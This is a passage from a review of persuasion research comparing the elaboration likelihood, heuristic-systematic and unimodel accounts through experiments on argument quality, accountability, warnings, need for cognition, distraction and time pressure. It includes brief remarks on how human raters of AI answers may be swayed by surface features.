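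It makes sense to consider who is making a claim when the claim is unclear. But the source's credibility affected these attitudes directly as well as through the thoughts, so it could count twice. A reader who already trusts a source, interprets its vague claims generously and then feels reassured by the content has no independent check on the source. The evidence for the path through thoughts is limited, though, because participants reported their attitudes before they listed their thoughts, and some of the thoughts may have been justifications for opinions they had already given.

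Chaiken and Ledgerwood describe a related experiment by Darke and colleagues (1998), who gave students no arguments. Instead, students learned that a poll of either 10 or 1,000 of their peers had found 80 percent in favor of comprehensive exams, or 80 percent against. When the exams were to start the following year, students came up with thoughts that favored the majority's view, and these thoughts influenced their attitudes. They also gave more weight to the larger poll. When the exams were ten years away, the majority's view influenced students directly, whatever the size of the poll. Motivated students were therefore more careful about whether the rule of trusting the majority applied, but once they accepted it, it affected what they thought.

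### How the two models compare

The two models agree on most of what their early experiments tested. In both, people need motivation and ability to think carefully, and cues have more influence when either is missing. Petty, Cacioppo and Schumann noted in their razor paper that their two routes had much in common with Chaiken's distinction. But the peripheral route is broader than heuristic processing. It also covers conditioning, in which people come to like something because it has repeatedly appeared with something pleasant, without needing a rule about who is likely to be right.

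Chaiken and Ledgerwood argue that the models differ because the two routes of the elaboration likelihood model exclude each other, while heuristic and systematic processing can occur together. This overstates the difference, since Petty and Cacioppo allow arguments and cues to both have some influence between the ends of their continuum. Their postulate about biased scrutiny can also accommodate the result for mixed arguments. The models differ more clearly over what happens to a cue when people think hard. Petty and Cacioppo expect its influence as a simple cue to shrink, while in Chaiken's model the rule can keep a separate influence on attitudes if the arguments don't contradict it. The results for the XT-100 support Chaiken, although an influence that seems separate from people's thoughts may only reflect thoughts they didn't list.

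The 1981 exam experiment supports Petty and Cacioppo. Chaiken and Ledgerwood explain such early results by attenuation, in which careful readers found something in the arguments that contradicted the cue. But when the exam was to be introduced soon and the arguments were strong, the expert source agreed with the arguments. It should have made students more favorable, yet it made almost no difference. Although the experiment had so few students in each condition that it could easily have missed a modest effect, it shows no sign of additivity.

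The models also differ on motives. Petty and Cacioppo assume that people want correct attitudes, and Chaiken and her colleagues added two other motives. Defense motivation is the desire to protect one's interests, identity or existing opinions, and impression motivation is the desire to express opinions that other people will accept. Either can bias careful thinking and affect which heuristic a person uses. For example, someone may trust an expert who supports her values, but if an expert threatens them, she may dismiss him because he belongs to another group.

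Chen and colleagues (1996) tested impression motivation by having participants prepare for a discussion with a partner whose opinion they knew. Some had first read stories that made them think about getting along with people, while others had read stories about finding the right answer. Both groups then read the same balanced essay and listed about the same number of relevant thoughts, but only the first group's thoughts leaned toward the partner's opinion.

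Giner-Sorolla and Chaiken (1997) studied defense motivation using a campus issue in which students had a personal stake. Students considered a poll more reliable when it supported their interests. When they had arguments to read as well, an unwelcome poll led them to think more about the arguments. A welcome poll left them confident enough to follow their interests without much further thought. The elaboration likelihood model can accommodate this result as a case of motives affecting scrutiny, but the sufficiency principle predicts it more directly, because a welcome poll closes the confidence gap and an unwelcome one widens it.

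## What counts as a strong argument, and whether there are two routes at all

Both models rely on messages that pretest readers have sorted into strong and weak, and in both, persuasion by arguments is a different process from persuasion by cues. Critics have attacked both assumptions.

### Is the main prediction true by definition?

A message counts as "strong" because pretest readers had favorable thoughts in response to it, so it may seem trivial that strong messages persuade careful thinkers more than weak ones do. In a 1990 book, O'Keefe compared this finding to the discovery that bachelors are unmarried. He argued that if an experiment found no difference in persuasion between strong and weak messages among highly motivated readers, researchers would conclude that the messages had not differed in strength or that the readers had not been thinking carefully, rather than that the model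 was wrong.

Five years later O'Keefe, in *Argumentation studies and dual-process models of persuasion*, pointed out that Petty and Cacioppo had admitted to ignoring "the specific qualities that render some arguments cogent and others specious." He thought the strong exam messages contained better arguments, with more relevant evidence and more desirable benefits. That was the most plausible explanation of their success, but nobody had yet shown it. To show it, researchers would need a standard of argument quality that doesn't depend on how readers react.

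The best defense of Petty and Cacioppo's method is that they use the messages to detect how hard people are thinking. To find out whether relevance makes people think harder, they need two messages that careful readers react to differently, whatever the reason for the difference. Nothing in their definition of a strong argument implies that students will think harder about an exam due next year than about one ten years away, so that prediction could have failed. The prediction is also about attitudes rather than the thoughts that define a strong argument, and a reader can think well of a message's points without changing her mind.

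This defense covers experiments on how much people think, but not the more hopeful claim that people who think hard respond to an argument's merits. Researchers can also still blame the messages whenever the expected gap doesn't appear, unless the experiment measured scrutiny in another way.

### Likely benefits and desirable ones

An argument for a policy usually claims that the policy will bring some benefit. A reader can doubt that the benefit will follow or that it is worth having. Areni and Lutz (1988), in *The role of argument quality in the elaboration likelihood model*, argued that the standard messages don't separate the likelihood of the benefit from its desirability, which they called argument strength and argument valence. When participants judged the exam arguments on both, they rated the benefits claimed in the strong arguments as more desirable than those in the weak ones,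 but no more likely to follow.

A student can prefer a higher starting salary to more anxiety without examining any evidence. The gap between strong and weak arguments in the experiments may therefore show only that motivated students notice which outcomes they would like. This possibility is a problem for the usual interpretation of the experiments.

Van Enschot, Hustinx and Hoeken checked the eighteen exam arguments against an independent standard in *A Normative And Empirical Approach*. Two judges, one of them a lecturer in argumentation, identified the type of reasoning in each argument and answered a set of critical questions about it. The Duke University argument, one of the strong ones, failed the question of whether anything other than harder work and better teaching could explain the rise in grades. The judges decided that students might instead have stopped spending time on irrelevant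 subjects.

Overall, though, the strong arguments did better, with about 90 percent of the judges' answers favorable and 3 percent unfavorable, compared with 71 and 25 percent for the weak ones. The weak arguments had more flaws in both likelihood and desirability. This supports O'Keefe's hunch, though the evidence is limited to two judges and one set of messages. It may also explain Areni and Lutz's result, if ordinary readers didn't notice that the weak arguments made a less convincing case that the benefits would follow.

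Van Enschot and colleagues tested this by keeping the benefits the same and weakening only the evidence for them. Sixty students read a case for an oral final exam, which would start either at their own university the next year or at Leiden in about ten years. Each text promised better grades, better teaching and higher starting salaries. The weak version contained three flaws:

- The university where grades had risen by 34 percent had also replaced all its lectures with tutorials in the same period.
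- The claim that the exam improved teaching came from a teacher, where the strong version cited the Ministry of Education.
- The only evidence on salaries came from a hotel and catering school, which isn't a university.

These flaws made no detectable difference to the students' attitudes, even when the exam was coming to their own university. With fifteen students in each condition, the experiment could have missed a modest effect on attitudes, and the difference in reported involvement between the two groups was barely significant. But the thought lists don't depend on detecting a small difference between groups. The students had about three minutes to write down their thoughts just after reading the text, and only two of the 302 thoughts they listed mentioned any of the flaws.

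A follow-up by Hustinx, van Enschot and Hoeken, *Argument quality and persuasion in the Elaboration Likelihood Model*, varied likelihood and desirability separately. Texts that made the benefits seem more desirable were more persuasive, while better support for the claim that the benefits would follow had no such effect. Involvement didn't change either result, which is awkward for the elaboration likelihood model because it predicts that involved readers will respond more to argument quality. A defender could answer that recognizing a desirable outcome takes so little thought that uninvolved readers can do it too. But then experiments that vary desirability are a poor way to measure scrutiny.

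### Convincing is not the same as true

An argument counts as "strong" if it convinces readers given the knowledge and skill they already have, so a false argument without a visible flaw also counts. If the Duke University study never took place, a student could not discover that by rereading the paragraph. The Nijmegen judges, who were looking for faults, saw no reason to doubt that grades had risen.

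Some flaws can be found only by checking facts outside the text. Others, like the hotel school, are visible in the text to a reader who knows what to look for. O'Keefe expected people to be good at spotting some kinds of flaw and bad at others even when they think hard, and he cited evidence that careful readers give a single example too much weight compared with a statistical summary. Motivating a rater to read an AI model's rationale closely will therefore help only with errors the rater can recognize.

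### One route or two

Kruglanski and Thompson (1999), in *Persuasion by a Single Route*, rejected the distinction between persuasion by arguments and persuasion by cues. Their theory, the unimodel, holds that people always reach a conclusion by applying a rule to a piece of evidence. Suppose a Dr. Smith says that freon destroys the ozone layer and that the government should therefore ban it. One listener accepts the conclusion because he believes that anything harmful to the ozone layer should be banned. Another accepts it because he believes that experts are right and knows that Dr. Smith is an expert. Both listeners reason in the same way, but from different rules.

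On this view, how much a piece of evidence counts depends on how relevant the person thinks it is, how long and complicated it is, when it appears, and whether the person has in mind the rule needed to draw a conclusion from it. Arguments are not always at a disadvantage to cues on these points. For example, a scientist's credentials may run to several pages, while an argument may take one line.

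Kruglanski and Thompson argued that cues looked special in experiments because researchers usually presented them briefly and before the arguments. They examined thirteen influential studies, including the exam experiment, the razor experiment and the answering-machine experiment. In their table, the cue came before the arguments in ten studies and at the same time in three, though their text gives nine and four. They judged the cue easier to process in all thirteen. Length can't be the whole explanation, since they reported that the cue and the arguments were about equally long in two of the studies, including Chaiken's 1980 work on likability.

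### Experiments with a long résumé

If the unimodel is right, a long and complicated cue should work like an argument, persuading people only when they are motivated and able to read it. Kruglanski and Thompson tested this prediction in three experiments with students at the University of Maryland. The students read a one-page résumé of a Mr. Whittaker, followed by his letter in favor of a comprehensive exam for seniors. In one version of the résumé he worked on university curricula, and in the other on physical education, with an emphasis on elementary school pupils with special needs. The letter was the same both times and contained four fairly weak arguments and two strong ones.

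In the first experiment, the exam was planned for the next year, either at universities including Maryland or only at universities in the Midwest. In the second and third, it was always planned for Maryland, but half the students had to keep a nine-digit number in mind while they read. The third experiment also included a short version of the résumé, of about fifty words. The table shows how much more the students favored the exam, on a scale from −4 to +4, when the curriculum expert recommended it.

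| Source information | Exam at Maryland, no distraction | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment, one page | 1.17 | −.53 (exam in the Midwest) |
| Second experiment, one page | 1.45 | −.74 (distracted) |
| Third experiment, one page | 1.86 | −1.08 (distracted) |
| Third experiment, fifty words | 1.09 | 1.86 (distracted) |

The one-page résumé gave the expert an advantage only when students had both the motivation and the attention to read it. Expertise interacted with relevance in the first experiment (F = 4.78) and with distraction in the second (F = 6.88). Distraction didn't reduce the influence of the fifty-word version, and the difference between the long and short versions was also significant (F = 6.10). These results reverse the pattern of the 1981 exam experiment, where the source mattered mainly to students for whom the exam was remote.

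The negative numbers are harder to explain. The unimodel predicts that the expert's advantage will disappear when people can't or won't read the résumé, but in all three experiments inattentive students favored the exam more when the physical education specialist recommended it. The differences in the first two experiments were not significant on their own, but three unpredicted reversals in a row suggest that something besides the résumé's length was affecting these students.

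In a fourth experiment, which used no cue, 174 students read two one-sentence arguments for the exam and then a letter with six longer ones. Kruglanski and Thompson made each set either strong or weak. Among students who thought the exam was at least ten years away, strong opening sentences raised the average rating from .93 to 2.20, while the quality of the letter made almost no difference (1.51 against 1.59). Among those expecting the exam the following year, the quality of the letter made a large difference (.33 against 1.94) and that of the opening sentences made little (1.12 against 1.32). The short early arguments therefore had the same kind of effect as a cue. The interaction for the short arguments was barely significant (F = 3.99), and the one for the long arguments was clearer (F = 6.59).

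Haugtvedt and Wegener (1994) had earlier found almost the opposite effect of order. Their participants read two opposing messages of similar strength. Involved readers gave more weight to the first message, and uninvolved readers gave more weight to the second. Kruglanski and Thompson suggest that involved readers may have formed an opinion during the first message, which then biased how they read the second. The two experiments differ in several ways, but their conflicting results make it hard to say that early information generally has more influence on hurried readers.

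### What the two camps can answer

The journal published the article with fifteen commentaries, including one from Petty's group and one from Chaiken's. Kruglanski and Thompson defended their position in a closing reply, *The illusory second mode, or the cue is the message*. The dispute is largely about what the older models mean by a cue.

Kruglanski and Thompson define cues as information outside the message's arguments, which in practice is mostly information about the source. Petty and Cacioppo define a cue by the role it plays, as with the endorsers in the shampoo and razor ads. By that definition, a page of credentials that a student studies closely may not be a cue, or it may bias her thinking about the exam. Chaiken and her colleagues have a similar answer, because they had defined systematic processing as analyzing all the information relevant to a judgment, which can include a résumé.

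Students listed their thoughts after giving their opinions. Kruglanski and Thompson found that thoughts about the letter's six arguments did not explain the effect of the long résumé, but thoughts about the exam in general and new arguments that students came up with themselves did. They concluded that the students had thought hard without using the central route, which they took to cover only thoughts about the arguments in the message. This definition is narrower than the usual one. O'Keefe, for instance, counts arguments that people remember or devise themselves as elaboration. If the broader definition is right, the résumé biased the students' elaboration, as both older models allow.

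This reply creates a problem for Petty and Cacioppo, who had allowed that the peripheral route can take some effort. If they reclassify every cue that takes effort to understand, their claim that cues gain influence as scrutiny falls becomes the claim that easy-to-use information gains influence as scrutiny falls, which is very close to the unimodel's own claim.

To establish the unimodel, an experiment would have to match source information and arguments for length, difficulty, position and perceived relevance, and then show that motivation and distraction affect them equally. The résumé experiments never varied the quality of the arguments, and the fourth experiment had no source cue, so none of them made that comparison directly. To defend two routes, Petty's or Chaiken's side would have to find a difference that remains after the same matching. The claim that scrutiny makes attitudes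 last longer doesn't yet establish such a difference. In a 1985 study by Petty, Cacioppo and Heesacker, strong arguments came from a prestigious source and weak ones from an unprestigious source. Involved students' attitudes lasted longer, but Kruglanski and Thompson point out that these students may have thought carefully about the source as well. The unimodel also predicts that more thought makes attitudes last, whatever people are thinking about.

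Conditioning is a better candidate for a separate route, since it doesn't obviously involve drawing a conclusion from evidence. Kruglanski and Thompson accept that such cases might limit their theory, but reply that psychologists haven't settled whether associations work differently from rules, and that an emotional argument can trigger associations too.

They also grant that the older models work very well when a brief cue precedes long arguments. A rater reading a long rationale from an AI model is often in that position, because the rationale's length and apparent confidence are obvious before its reasoning is. All three theories then predict that surface features will sway hurried readers. The unimodel also predicts that a short, clear argument can sway them, because it takes no more effort to process than a cue.

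## What makes people want to scrutinize: relevance, accountability, warnings and need for cognition

Both models and the unimodel assume that people scrutinize a message only if something makes the effort worthwhile. O'Keefe describes two leading sources of that motivation, which are how much the issue affects a person and need for cognition, a stable tendency to seek out and enjoy effortful thinking. Experimenters have also tried to motivate scrutiny by giving people sole responsibility for a judgment, asking them to justify it to someone, or warning them that a message was coming or that its author wanted to change their minds.

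A motivator that makes people think harder should widen the gap in persuasiveness between strong and weak messages, while one that only makes them suspicious should lower agreement with both.

### Personal relevance

By the late 1970s, psychologists had conflicting evidence about whether people who care about an issue are harder or easier to persuade. Petty and Cacioppo proposed an explanation for both findings in *Issue Involvement Can Increase or Decrease Persuasion by Enhancing Message-Relevant Cognitive Responses* (1979). People who care think more about the message, so strong arguments persuade them more and weak arguments persuade them less.

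To test this, they had students listen to a strong or a weak case for a comprehensive exam for seniors. Some students believed their own university was considering the exam, and others believed a distant one was. Students who thought the exam might come to their own university agreed more with the strong case and less with the weak one, and their thoughts about each case shifted in the same direction. The 1981 exam experiment found the same pattern. Relevance therefore doesn't make people easier or harder to persuade in general.

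Personal involvement can also protect people from cues that have nothing to do with the issue. *Personal involvement and the robustness of perceptual salience effects* reports two experiments that varied how visually prominent each speaker was in a two-person conversation. Observers tend to give a prominent speaker too much weight. Highly involved observers' ratings followed the arguments whichever speaker stood out, while less involved observers judged without much thought. The first experiment varied whether the issue would affect the observers. The second compared people who already differed in involvement, so other differences between them could explain its result.

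A Purdue University doctoral dissertation, *The effects of involvement, argument strength, and topic knowledge on persuasion*, found in two experiments that relevance increased the advantage of strong arguments over weak ones only for people who knew little about the issue. Participants rated their own knowledge in the first experiment. In the second, the experimenter varied it, which makes it less likely that some other trait of knowledgeable people was responsible. The dissertation attributes the result to relevance mattering when an attitude is still easy to change. Knowledge makes people better able to scrutinize arguments, but it may also leave them with opinions that extra motivation won't change, which complicates the usual advice to pick knowledgeable judges and then raise the stakes for them.

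People can also put extra effort into defending an opinion. In a 1976 study by Cialdini and others, cited by Petty and colleagues, people who expected to discuss an issue with an opponent prepared more arguments for their own side when the issue was personally relevant. The word "involvement" covers several such situations, and Johnson and Eagly argue that researchers should distinguish three types.

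Combining two motivators doesn't always increase scrutiny. In 1981 Petty, Cacioppo and Heesacker turned some of a speaker's statements into rhetorical questions, such as whether an exam wouldn't help students get into graduate school. When the issue had little relevance to listeners, the questions made them think more about the arguments. When it was highly relevant, the questions interrupted the thinking they were already doing, and strong arguments lost some of their persuasive advantage over weak ones.

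### Sharing the job with others

People pull a rope less hard and shout less loudly when others do it with them. In *The Effects of Group Diffusion of Cognitive Effort on Attitudes*, Petty, Harkins and Williams (1980) asked whether the same is true of thinking. They had students evaluate written material and led some to believe they were the only evaluator and others that they were one of several. Students who thought they shared the task reported putting in less effort.

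Sharing responsibility had the opposite effect to higher relevance. The students who shared responsibility rated a strong message less favorably than sole evaluators did, and a weak message more favorably. This matters for anyone who collects evaluations, because a careless group's ratings make differences in quality harder to see.

*Cognitive effort in additive task groups* (1985) found something similar in judgments that don't involve persuasion. Participants combined several pieces of information into one rating. Individual judges used more of the information than people who believed they were one of several evaluators. A linear model, which gives each piece of information a fixed weight and adds up the results, also predicted the individual judges' ratings better, so they had apparently applied their own standards more consistently. The second of the two experiments replicated the first,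 though with only 41 participants.

Later research on groups found that people work about as hard together as alone when they believe that someone can identify their individual contribution. Some work harder in a group than alone when they care about the task and expect their partners to do badly. When developers collect several ratings of each AI answer, averaging cancels out some of the raters' random errors, but raters who know that others are scoring the same answer may read it less closely.

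### Having to justify a judgment

In this research, accountability means expecting that one may have to explain one's views or decisions to someone else. Few accountability experiments used strong and weak messages, so most of the evidence comes from other signs of careful thought.

Philip Tetlock, a psychologist then at Berkeley, conducted several of the best-known experiments on accountability. In *Accountability and Complexity of Thought* (1983), students wrote down their thoughts on controversial issues and then gave their opinions. Some expected to remain anonymous, while others expected to justify their opinions to someone whose views were liberal, conservative, or unknown to them. Coders then scored the complexity of each student's thoughts by how many sides of an issue the student distinguished and whether the student connected them.

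Students who knew the other person's views moved their own opinions toward them, and their thinking was no more complex than that of the anonymous students. Only students who didn't know those views wrote more complex thoughts. They had no safe position to adopt, so they had to anticipate objections from more than one side.

Two other experiments showed that the effect of accountability depends on when people learn they will have to justify their judgments. In one, participants read the evidence from a murder case. Those who didn't expect to justify their verdict gave too much weight to whatever they read first, so their view of the defendant's guilt depended on the order of the evidence. Participants who knew before reading that they would have to justify their verdict didn't show this bias, but those who learned it only afterward did.

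In the other experiment, people read an essay on affirmative action whose writer had no choice about which side to argue. Readers commonly assume that such a writer believes what the essay says. Those who expected to justify their impressions made this mistake less often, but again only if they knew before they read the essay. Accountability seems to work by changing how people take in information, so asking for reasons afterward can't make up for careless reading.

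Asking people to justify an opinion they have already committed to can even make their thinking more one-sided. Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger (1989) had some people commit themselves to an opinion before asking for their thoughts about it. Those who expected to justify themselves then produced more one-sided thoughts in its defense. People who hadn't committed themselves, and didn't know their audience's views, first looked for weaknesses in their own position.

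Lerner and Tetlock (1999), in *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, reviewed the experiments that had accumulated by then and asked when accountability reduces bias, when it makes no difference and when it amplifies bias. In their account, it encourages careful and self-critical thinking mainly under a particular set of conditions:

- People learn that they will have to justify themselves before they form an opinion.
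- They don't know the audience's views.
- They believe that the audience cares about accuracy and knows something about the subject.
- The audience wants to know how they reached the judgment, not only whether it turned out well.
- They consider the audience's request for reasons legitimate.

Many workplaces lack several of these conditions. Employees usually know what their manager thinks, and they often have to explain themselves only after something has gone wrong.

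Tetlock's broader theory explains why people conform to an audience whose views they know. According to Psych Safety's *Accountability*, a summary of his 1985 essay, he assumed that people generally want the approval and respect of those to whom they answer. Agreeing with the audience is the easiest way to get it. *Do the Right Thing* looked for this outside the student laboratory, with account, research and creative staff from several advertising agencies in a simulated meeting about advertising copy. Accountability didn't always lead them to emphasize the most accurate information, and it could encourage them to emphasize information that was acceptable to the people they felt accountable to.

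More thought can make judgments worse when some of the information is useless. Tetlock and Boettger (1989) asked people to predict a student's grades from the hours the student spent studying, and in some cases added irrelevant personal details. These details diluted the effect of study hours, making predictions more moderate. The dilution was stronger among people who expected to justify their predictions, apparently because they tried harder to use everything they had read. A rater who has to justify a score might likewise give weight to padding in a long answer.

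Whether people answer for their method or for the result also matters. In an experiment by Simonson and Staw (1992), business students learned that a product they had chosen to promote was doing badly, and then decided how to divide further money. Those who expected to be evaluated on how they made the decision put less money into the failing product than those who expected to be evaluated on the outcome. *Process Versus Outcome Accountability*, a review chapter, describes the experimental evidence for the benefits of process accountability but identifies blind spots in that research. One risk is that people learn which procedure the reviewer prefers and follow it only for show. For example, a rater who must justify every score in writing can choose the score first and write the justification afterwards.

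### Warnings

A warning can tell people what a message will be about or that its author wants to change their minds. Both kinds usually make people harder to persuade, but they work differently.

Warning people of a message's topic can make them harder to persuade, but a warning immediately before the message has little effect because it leaves them no time to prepare. Freedman and Sears (1965) told high school students that they would hear a talk on why teenagers should not be allowed to drive. Students who were told ten minutes ahead changed their opinions less than those who were told just before the talk. Petty and Cacioppo (1977) found that students who expected a message against their views on an important issue used the time before it to think of objections.

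Hass and Grady (1975) compared warning people of a message's topic with warning them that it was meant to persuade. The topic warning increased resistance only when there was a delay before the message, while the warning of persuasive intent worked without a delay. People who know that someone wants to change their minds can look for faults as they read, so they don't need to prepare objections beforehand.

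Suspicious people might still judge arguments fairly, rejecting weak ones and accepting strong ones. Petty and Cacioppo tested this in a second 1979 paper, *Effects of Forewarning of Persuasive Intent and Involvement on Cognitive Responses and Persuasion*. Students heard strong arguments for the senior exam. Some first learned that the speaker had designed the recording to change students' minds, while others thought it was a journalism project. The researchers also varied whether the exam would affect the students personally.

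Students who received no warning agreed more with the message when the exam would affect them, as usual with strong arguments. The warning reduced agreement among these students but made little difference to those for whom the exam was remote. If it had merely made the involved students think harder, they should have found the strong arguments at least as convincing as before. Instead they argued against them. The same motivation that had helped them appreciate good arguments now helped them resist good arguments. (The experiment had no weak message, so it can't show how much of the students' resistance a weak one would have deserved.)

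A warning can also have the opposite effect before the message arrives. In a 2003 meta-analysis, Wendy Wood and Jeffrey Quinn found that people who expected an attempt to influence them sometimes moved toward the other side's position in advance. They were probably trying to avoid looking gullible later, since the message could change their views less if they already partly agreed. After people had received the message, warnings mostly produced resistance.

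Gallegos and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, showed about 1,600 Americans a message about a public policy and told them that an AI model wrote it, that a human expert wrote it, or nothing about its author. Most participants believed the label, but it didn't significantly affect how much the message changed their opinions. Information about the author therefore doesn't necessarily work like a warning of persuasive intent, even though many people take an AI label for a warning.

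### Need for cognition

Some people think hard about a message without any of these incentives. In *The need for cognition*, Cacioppo and Petty (1982) used four studies to develop a questionnaire that identifies them. In one study, university faculty scored higher than assembly-line workers. In *The efficient assessment of need for cognition*, Cacioppo, Petty and Kao (1984) published a shorter form with 18 statements, which most researchers have used since. A six-item version from 2020 is even quicker to complete and predicts related traits almost as well.

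Respondents rate how well each statement describes them. Someone with a high need for cognition agrees with "I would prefer complex to simple problems" and disagrees with "Thinking is not my idea of fun" and "I only think as hard as I have to." The statements are about enjoyment and preference, not skill, but Cacioppo and Petty found that scores rose with general intelligence, so a high scorer may also be better at spotting a bad argument.

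Cacioppo, Petty and Morris (1983) used strong and weak messages to test whether need for cognition scores predict scrutiny. According to Macmillan's textbook page *Need for Cognition*, students with high scores were more positive about a proposed comprehensive exam when the arguments for it were strong than when they were weak, while students with low scores were less sensitive to the difference. High scorers also remembered more of the arguments and reported thinking harder. The scale doesn't measure how easy someone is to persuade in general, because people who enjoy thinking respond better to strong arguments and worse to weak ones than other people do.

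The size of this effect is in doubt. *Effects of need for cognition on message evaluation, recall, and persuasion*, in FORRT's atlas of replications, lists a replication with 2,365 participants that found no reliable interaction between need for cognition and argument quality. *Observe, Hypothesize, Test, Repeat*, with 1,219 participants and a revised procedure, found a much smaller interaction than the study it repeated.

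The encyclopedia entry *Need for Cognition* reports that low scorers can match the quality and quantity of high scorers' thinking when a situation strongly calls for effort. This suggests that they usually think less because they don't enjoy it, rather than because they can't follow the arguments. When a situation demands very little, high scorers may not think much either.

Doubts about a speaker's honesty can make people scrutinize a message. Priester and Petty (1995) gave people a message from a speaker whose honesty was either clear or questionable. People low in need for cognition paid more attention to the quality of the arguments when they had reason to doubt the speaker. People high in need for cognition examined the arguments in both cases. The result fits Chaiken's sufficiency principle, since people who doubt a speaker are less confident than they want to be.

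Personal relevance can also make up for a low need for cognition. Axsom, Yates and Chaiken (1987) played a recorded debate in which the audience sounded either enthusiastic or unimpressed. The applause persuaded mainly listeners who had little at stake and also a low need for cognition. Either a personal stake or a high need for cognition was enough to reduce its influence.

In a study by See, Petty and Evans (2009), people received the same message, described in advance as either complex or simple. Those high in need for cognition examined it more closely when they expected it to be complex, and those low in need for cognition did so when they expected it to be simple. A text that looks technical might therefore get its closest reading from people who enjoy thinking hard, while others rely on cues. Calling a text simple can make the people who are normally most careful read it less carefully.

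More motivation also doesn't guarantee better judgment. In *Cognitive Biases: Mistakes or Missing Stakes?*, Enke and colleagues (2023) gave 1,236 college students in Nairobi reasoning problems that people commonly get wrong, with no performance pay, ordinary laboratory payments, or payments worth more than a month's income. With the largest payments, students took 40 percent longer to answer but performed little or no better. The study used puzzles rather than persuasive messages, so it doesn't test how much more persuasive strong arguments are than weak ones. But it measures effort and accuracy separately, which that comparison can't do, and it suggests that people who are already trying may need something other than a stronger reason to try.

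## What makes people unable to scrutinize: distraction, time pressure and difficult text

A juror may badly want to reach the right verdict and still be unable to follow two days of testimony about accounting. Like the tenant who can't understand the leaflet's legal language, she may end up relying on cues, such as which accountant has the better credentials. Higher stakes, or having to explain her verdict, might help a juror who isn't trying, but her difficulty is understanding the testimony.

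Lack of ability and lack of motivation look alike in an experiment's results, because either one narrows the gap between strong and weak arguments. To study ability separately, researchers give everyone the same reason to care and then interfere with their listening or reading. (Some people also bring more ability with them. Wood and colleagues found that people who could recall more about an issue responded more to the quality of the arguments.)

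### Distraction

In 1964 the psychologists Leon Festinger and Nathan Maccoby played fraternity members a speech attacking fraternities. Some men watched a film of the speaker, while others heard the same speech over an unrelated, amusing film. In some of the groups, the speech persuaded the distracted men more. Festinger and Maccoby suggested that people who disagree with a speaker silently argue back, and that the distraction kept the men from doing so.

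Others expected distraction to reduce persuasion because people learn less from a speech they can't attend to. A third explanation came from Festinger's own theory of cognitive dissonance, which holds that people adjust their attitudes to fit what they have done. Listening through a distraction takes effort, and people might justify the effort by deciding that the message was worth hearing. By the early 1970s, some studies had found that distraction increased persuasion, and others had found that it reduced it.

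Petty, Wells and Brock (1976), in *Distraction Can Enhance or Reduce Yielding to Propaganda*, saw that these explanations lead to different predictions when argument quality varies. If distraction disrupts the thoughts a message would otherwise provoke, its effect on persuasion should depend on whether those thoughts are favorable.

| How distraction works | Weak message | Strong message |
|---|---|---|
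| People learn less of the message | Less agreement | Less agreement |
| People justify the effort of listening | More agreement | More agreement |
| People have fewer of the thoughts they would have had | More agreement | Less agreement |

To test this, they had students listen over headphones to a case for raising tuition by 20 percent, made with either strong or weak arguments. While listening, the students watched a screen and recorded which quarter of it an X appeared in. To vary the distraction, the researchers made the X appear 0, 4, 12 or 20 times a minute. The task was meant to occupy the students' minds without drowning out the speech.

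The results matched the last row of the table. As the X appeared more often, students agreed more with the weak message and less with the strong one. When asked to list their thoughts, distracted students gave fewer counterarguments to the weak message and fewer favorable thoughts about the strong one, which probably explains the change in agreement. A second experiment with a different proposal found the same pattern.

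This explained much of the earlier disagreement. Festinger and Maccoby's audience could think of many objections to an attack on fraternities, so distraction helped the speaker. When an audience would have found the arguments convincing, distraction is more likely to hurt the speaker. But distraction can only disrupt thinking that would otherwise have taken place, so it should matter little to people who weren't going to scrutinize the message anyway. A task that made the speech impossible to hear would presumably make both strong and weak messages less persuasive.

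Albarracin and Wyer (2001), in *Elaborative and Nonelaborative Processing of a Behavior-Related Communication*, examined which part of people's thinking distraction disrupts. In their first experiment, 83 students wrote a letter about a happy or an infuriating experience and drank a Coke or a bitter tonic water, to put them in a good or bad mood. They then had five minutes to read a newsletter of about 650 words in favor of comprehensive exams. Some read it over quiet coffee-shop noise, while others also heard a loud conversation in which a male student tried to get to know a female student.

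Among undistracted students, strong arguments produced attitudes 2.61 points more favorable than weak ones, on a scale from −5 to +5. Among distracted students the gap was .62, which was significantly smaller (F = 5.82). By contrast, happy students favored the exams 1.79 points more than angry students did when distracted, but no more than angry students did when undistracted.

The distracted students still understood much of what they read. They rated how likely each promised benefit was, and these ratings were about 2.1 points higher for strong arguments than for weak ones, whether or not a conversation was playing. Albarracin and Wyer concluded that distracted readers could judge the individual claims but had trouble combining them into an overall opinion, so the readers relied on their mood instead. Someone can therefore answer questions about each part of a text correctly and still give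 it a careless overall rating.

### Time pressure

Psychologists have studied time limits in persuasion less than distraction. A direct test has to limit reading time and vary argument quality, and preferably include a surface cue. Speeding up a recording isn't ideal, because it also changes the pitch and timing of the voice. Sparks and Areni (2008) avoided this problem in *Style Versus Substance* by using a printed text.

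In one experiment, 118 business students were given a transcript of about 600 words in which a man recommended a fictitious computer scanner, the Scann-X. Half the students had five minutes to read it. The others had 20 seconds, when most adults would need two or three minutes, and knew beforehand that they would have to hurry. The man's arguments were either strong or weak. In the strong version, for example, he said the scanner took 5 to 10 seconds per page and had a five-year warranty. In the weak version, he said it took 5 to 10 minutes per page and had a 30-day warranty. As a surface cue, half the transcripts were full of hesitations such as "um," "I guess" and "you know," which make a speaker sound unsure. The table shows how the students rated buying the scanner, from 1 to 7.

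| Arguments and speaking style | Five minutes | Twenty seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Strong arguments, fluent speaker | 5.68 | 5.13 |
| Strong arguments, hesitant speaker | 4.42 | 4.05 |
| Weak arguments, fluent speaker | 3.70 | 3.63 |
| Weak arguments, hesitant speaker | 3.04 | 3.44 |

The hurried students took in much less of the text, correctly answering an average of 1.1 of five questions about it, compared with 3.4 for the others. Their correct answers were mostly about the first two arguments. The gap between strong and weak arguments narrowed from about 1.7 points to 1.1. Both models predict a narrower gap, but the change is only about one and a half times its standard error, calculated from the published means and standard deviations, so it could easily be chance.

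The thoughts the hurried students listed are better evidence that they scrutinized the arguments less. The number of positive thoughts about the arguments minus the number of negative ones differed between the strong and weak versions by 2.8 for students given five minutes and by 1.0 for those given 20 seconds.

Hurried students could still tell the scanners apart, which is less surprising given how simple the arguments were. A price or a warranty period takes a second to read and needs no further reasoning, so people can use it even in a hurry, as the unimodel predicts. Hurried readers might not be able to use an argument that requires following several steps, but this experiment had none.

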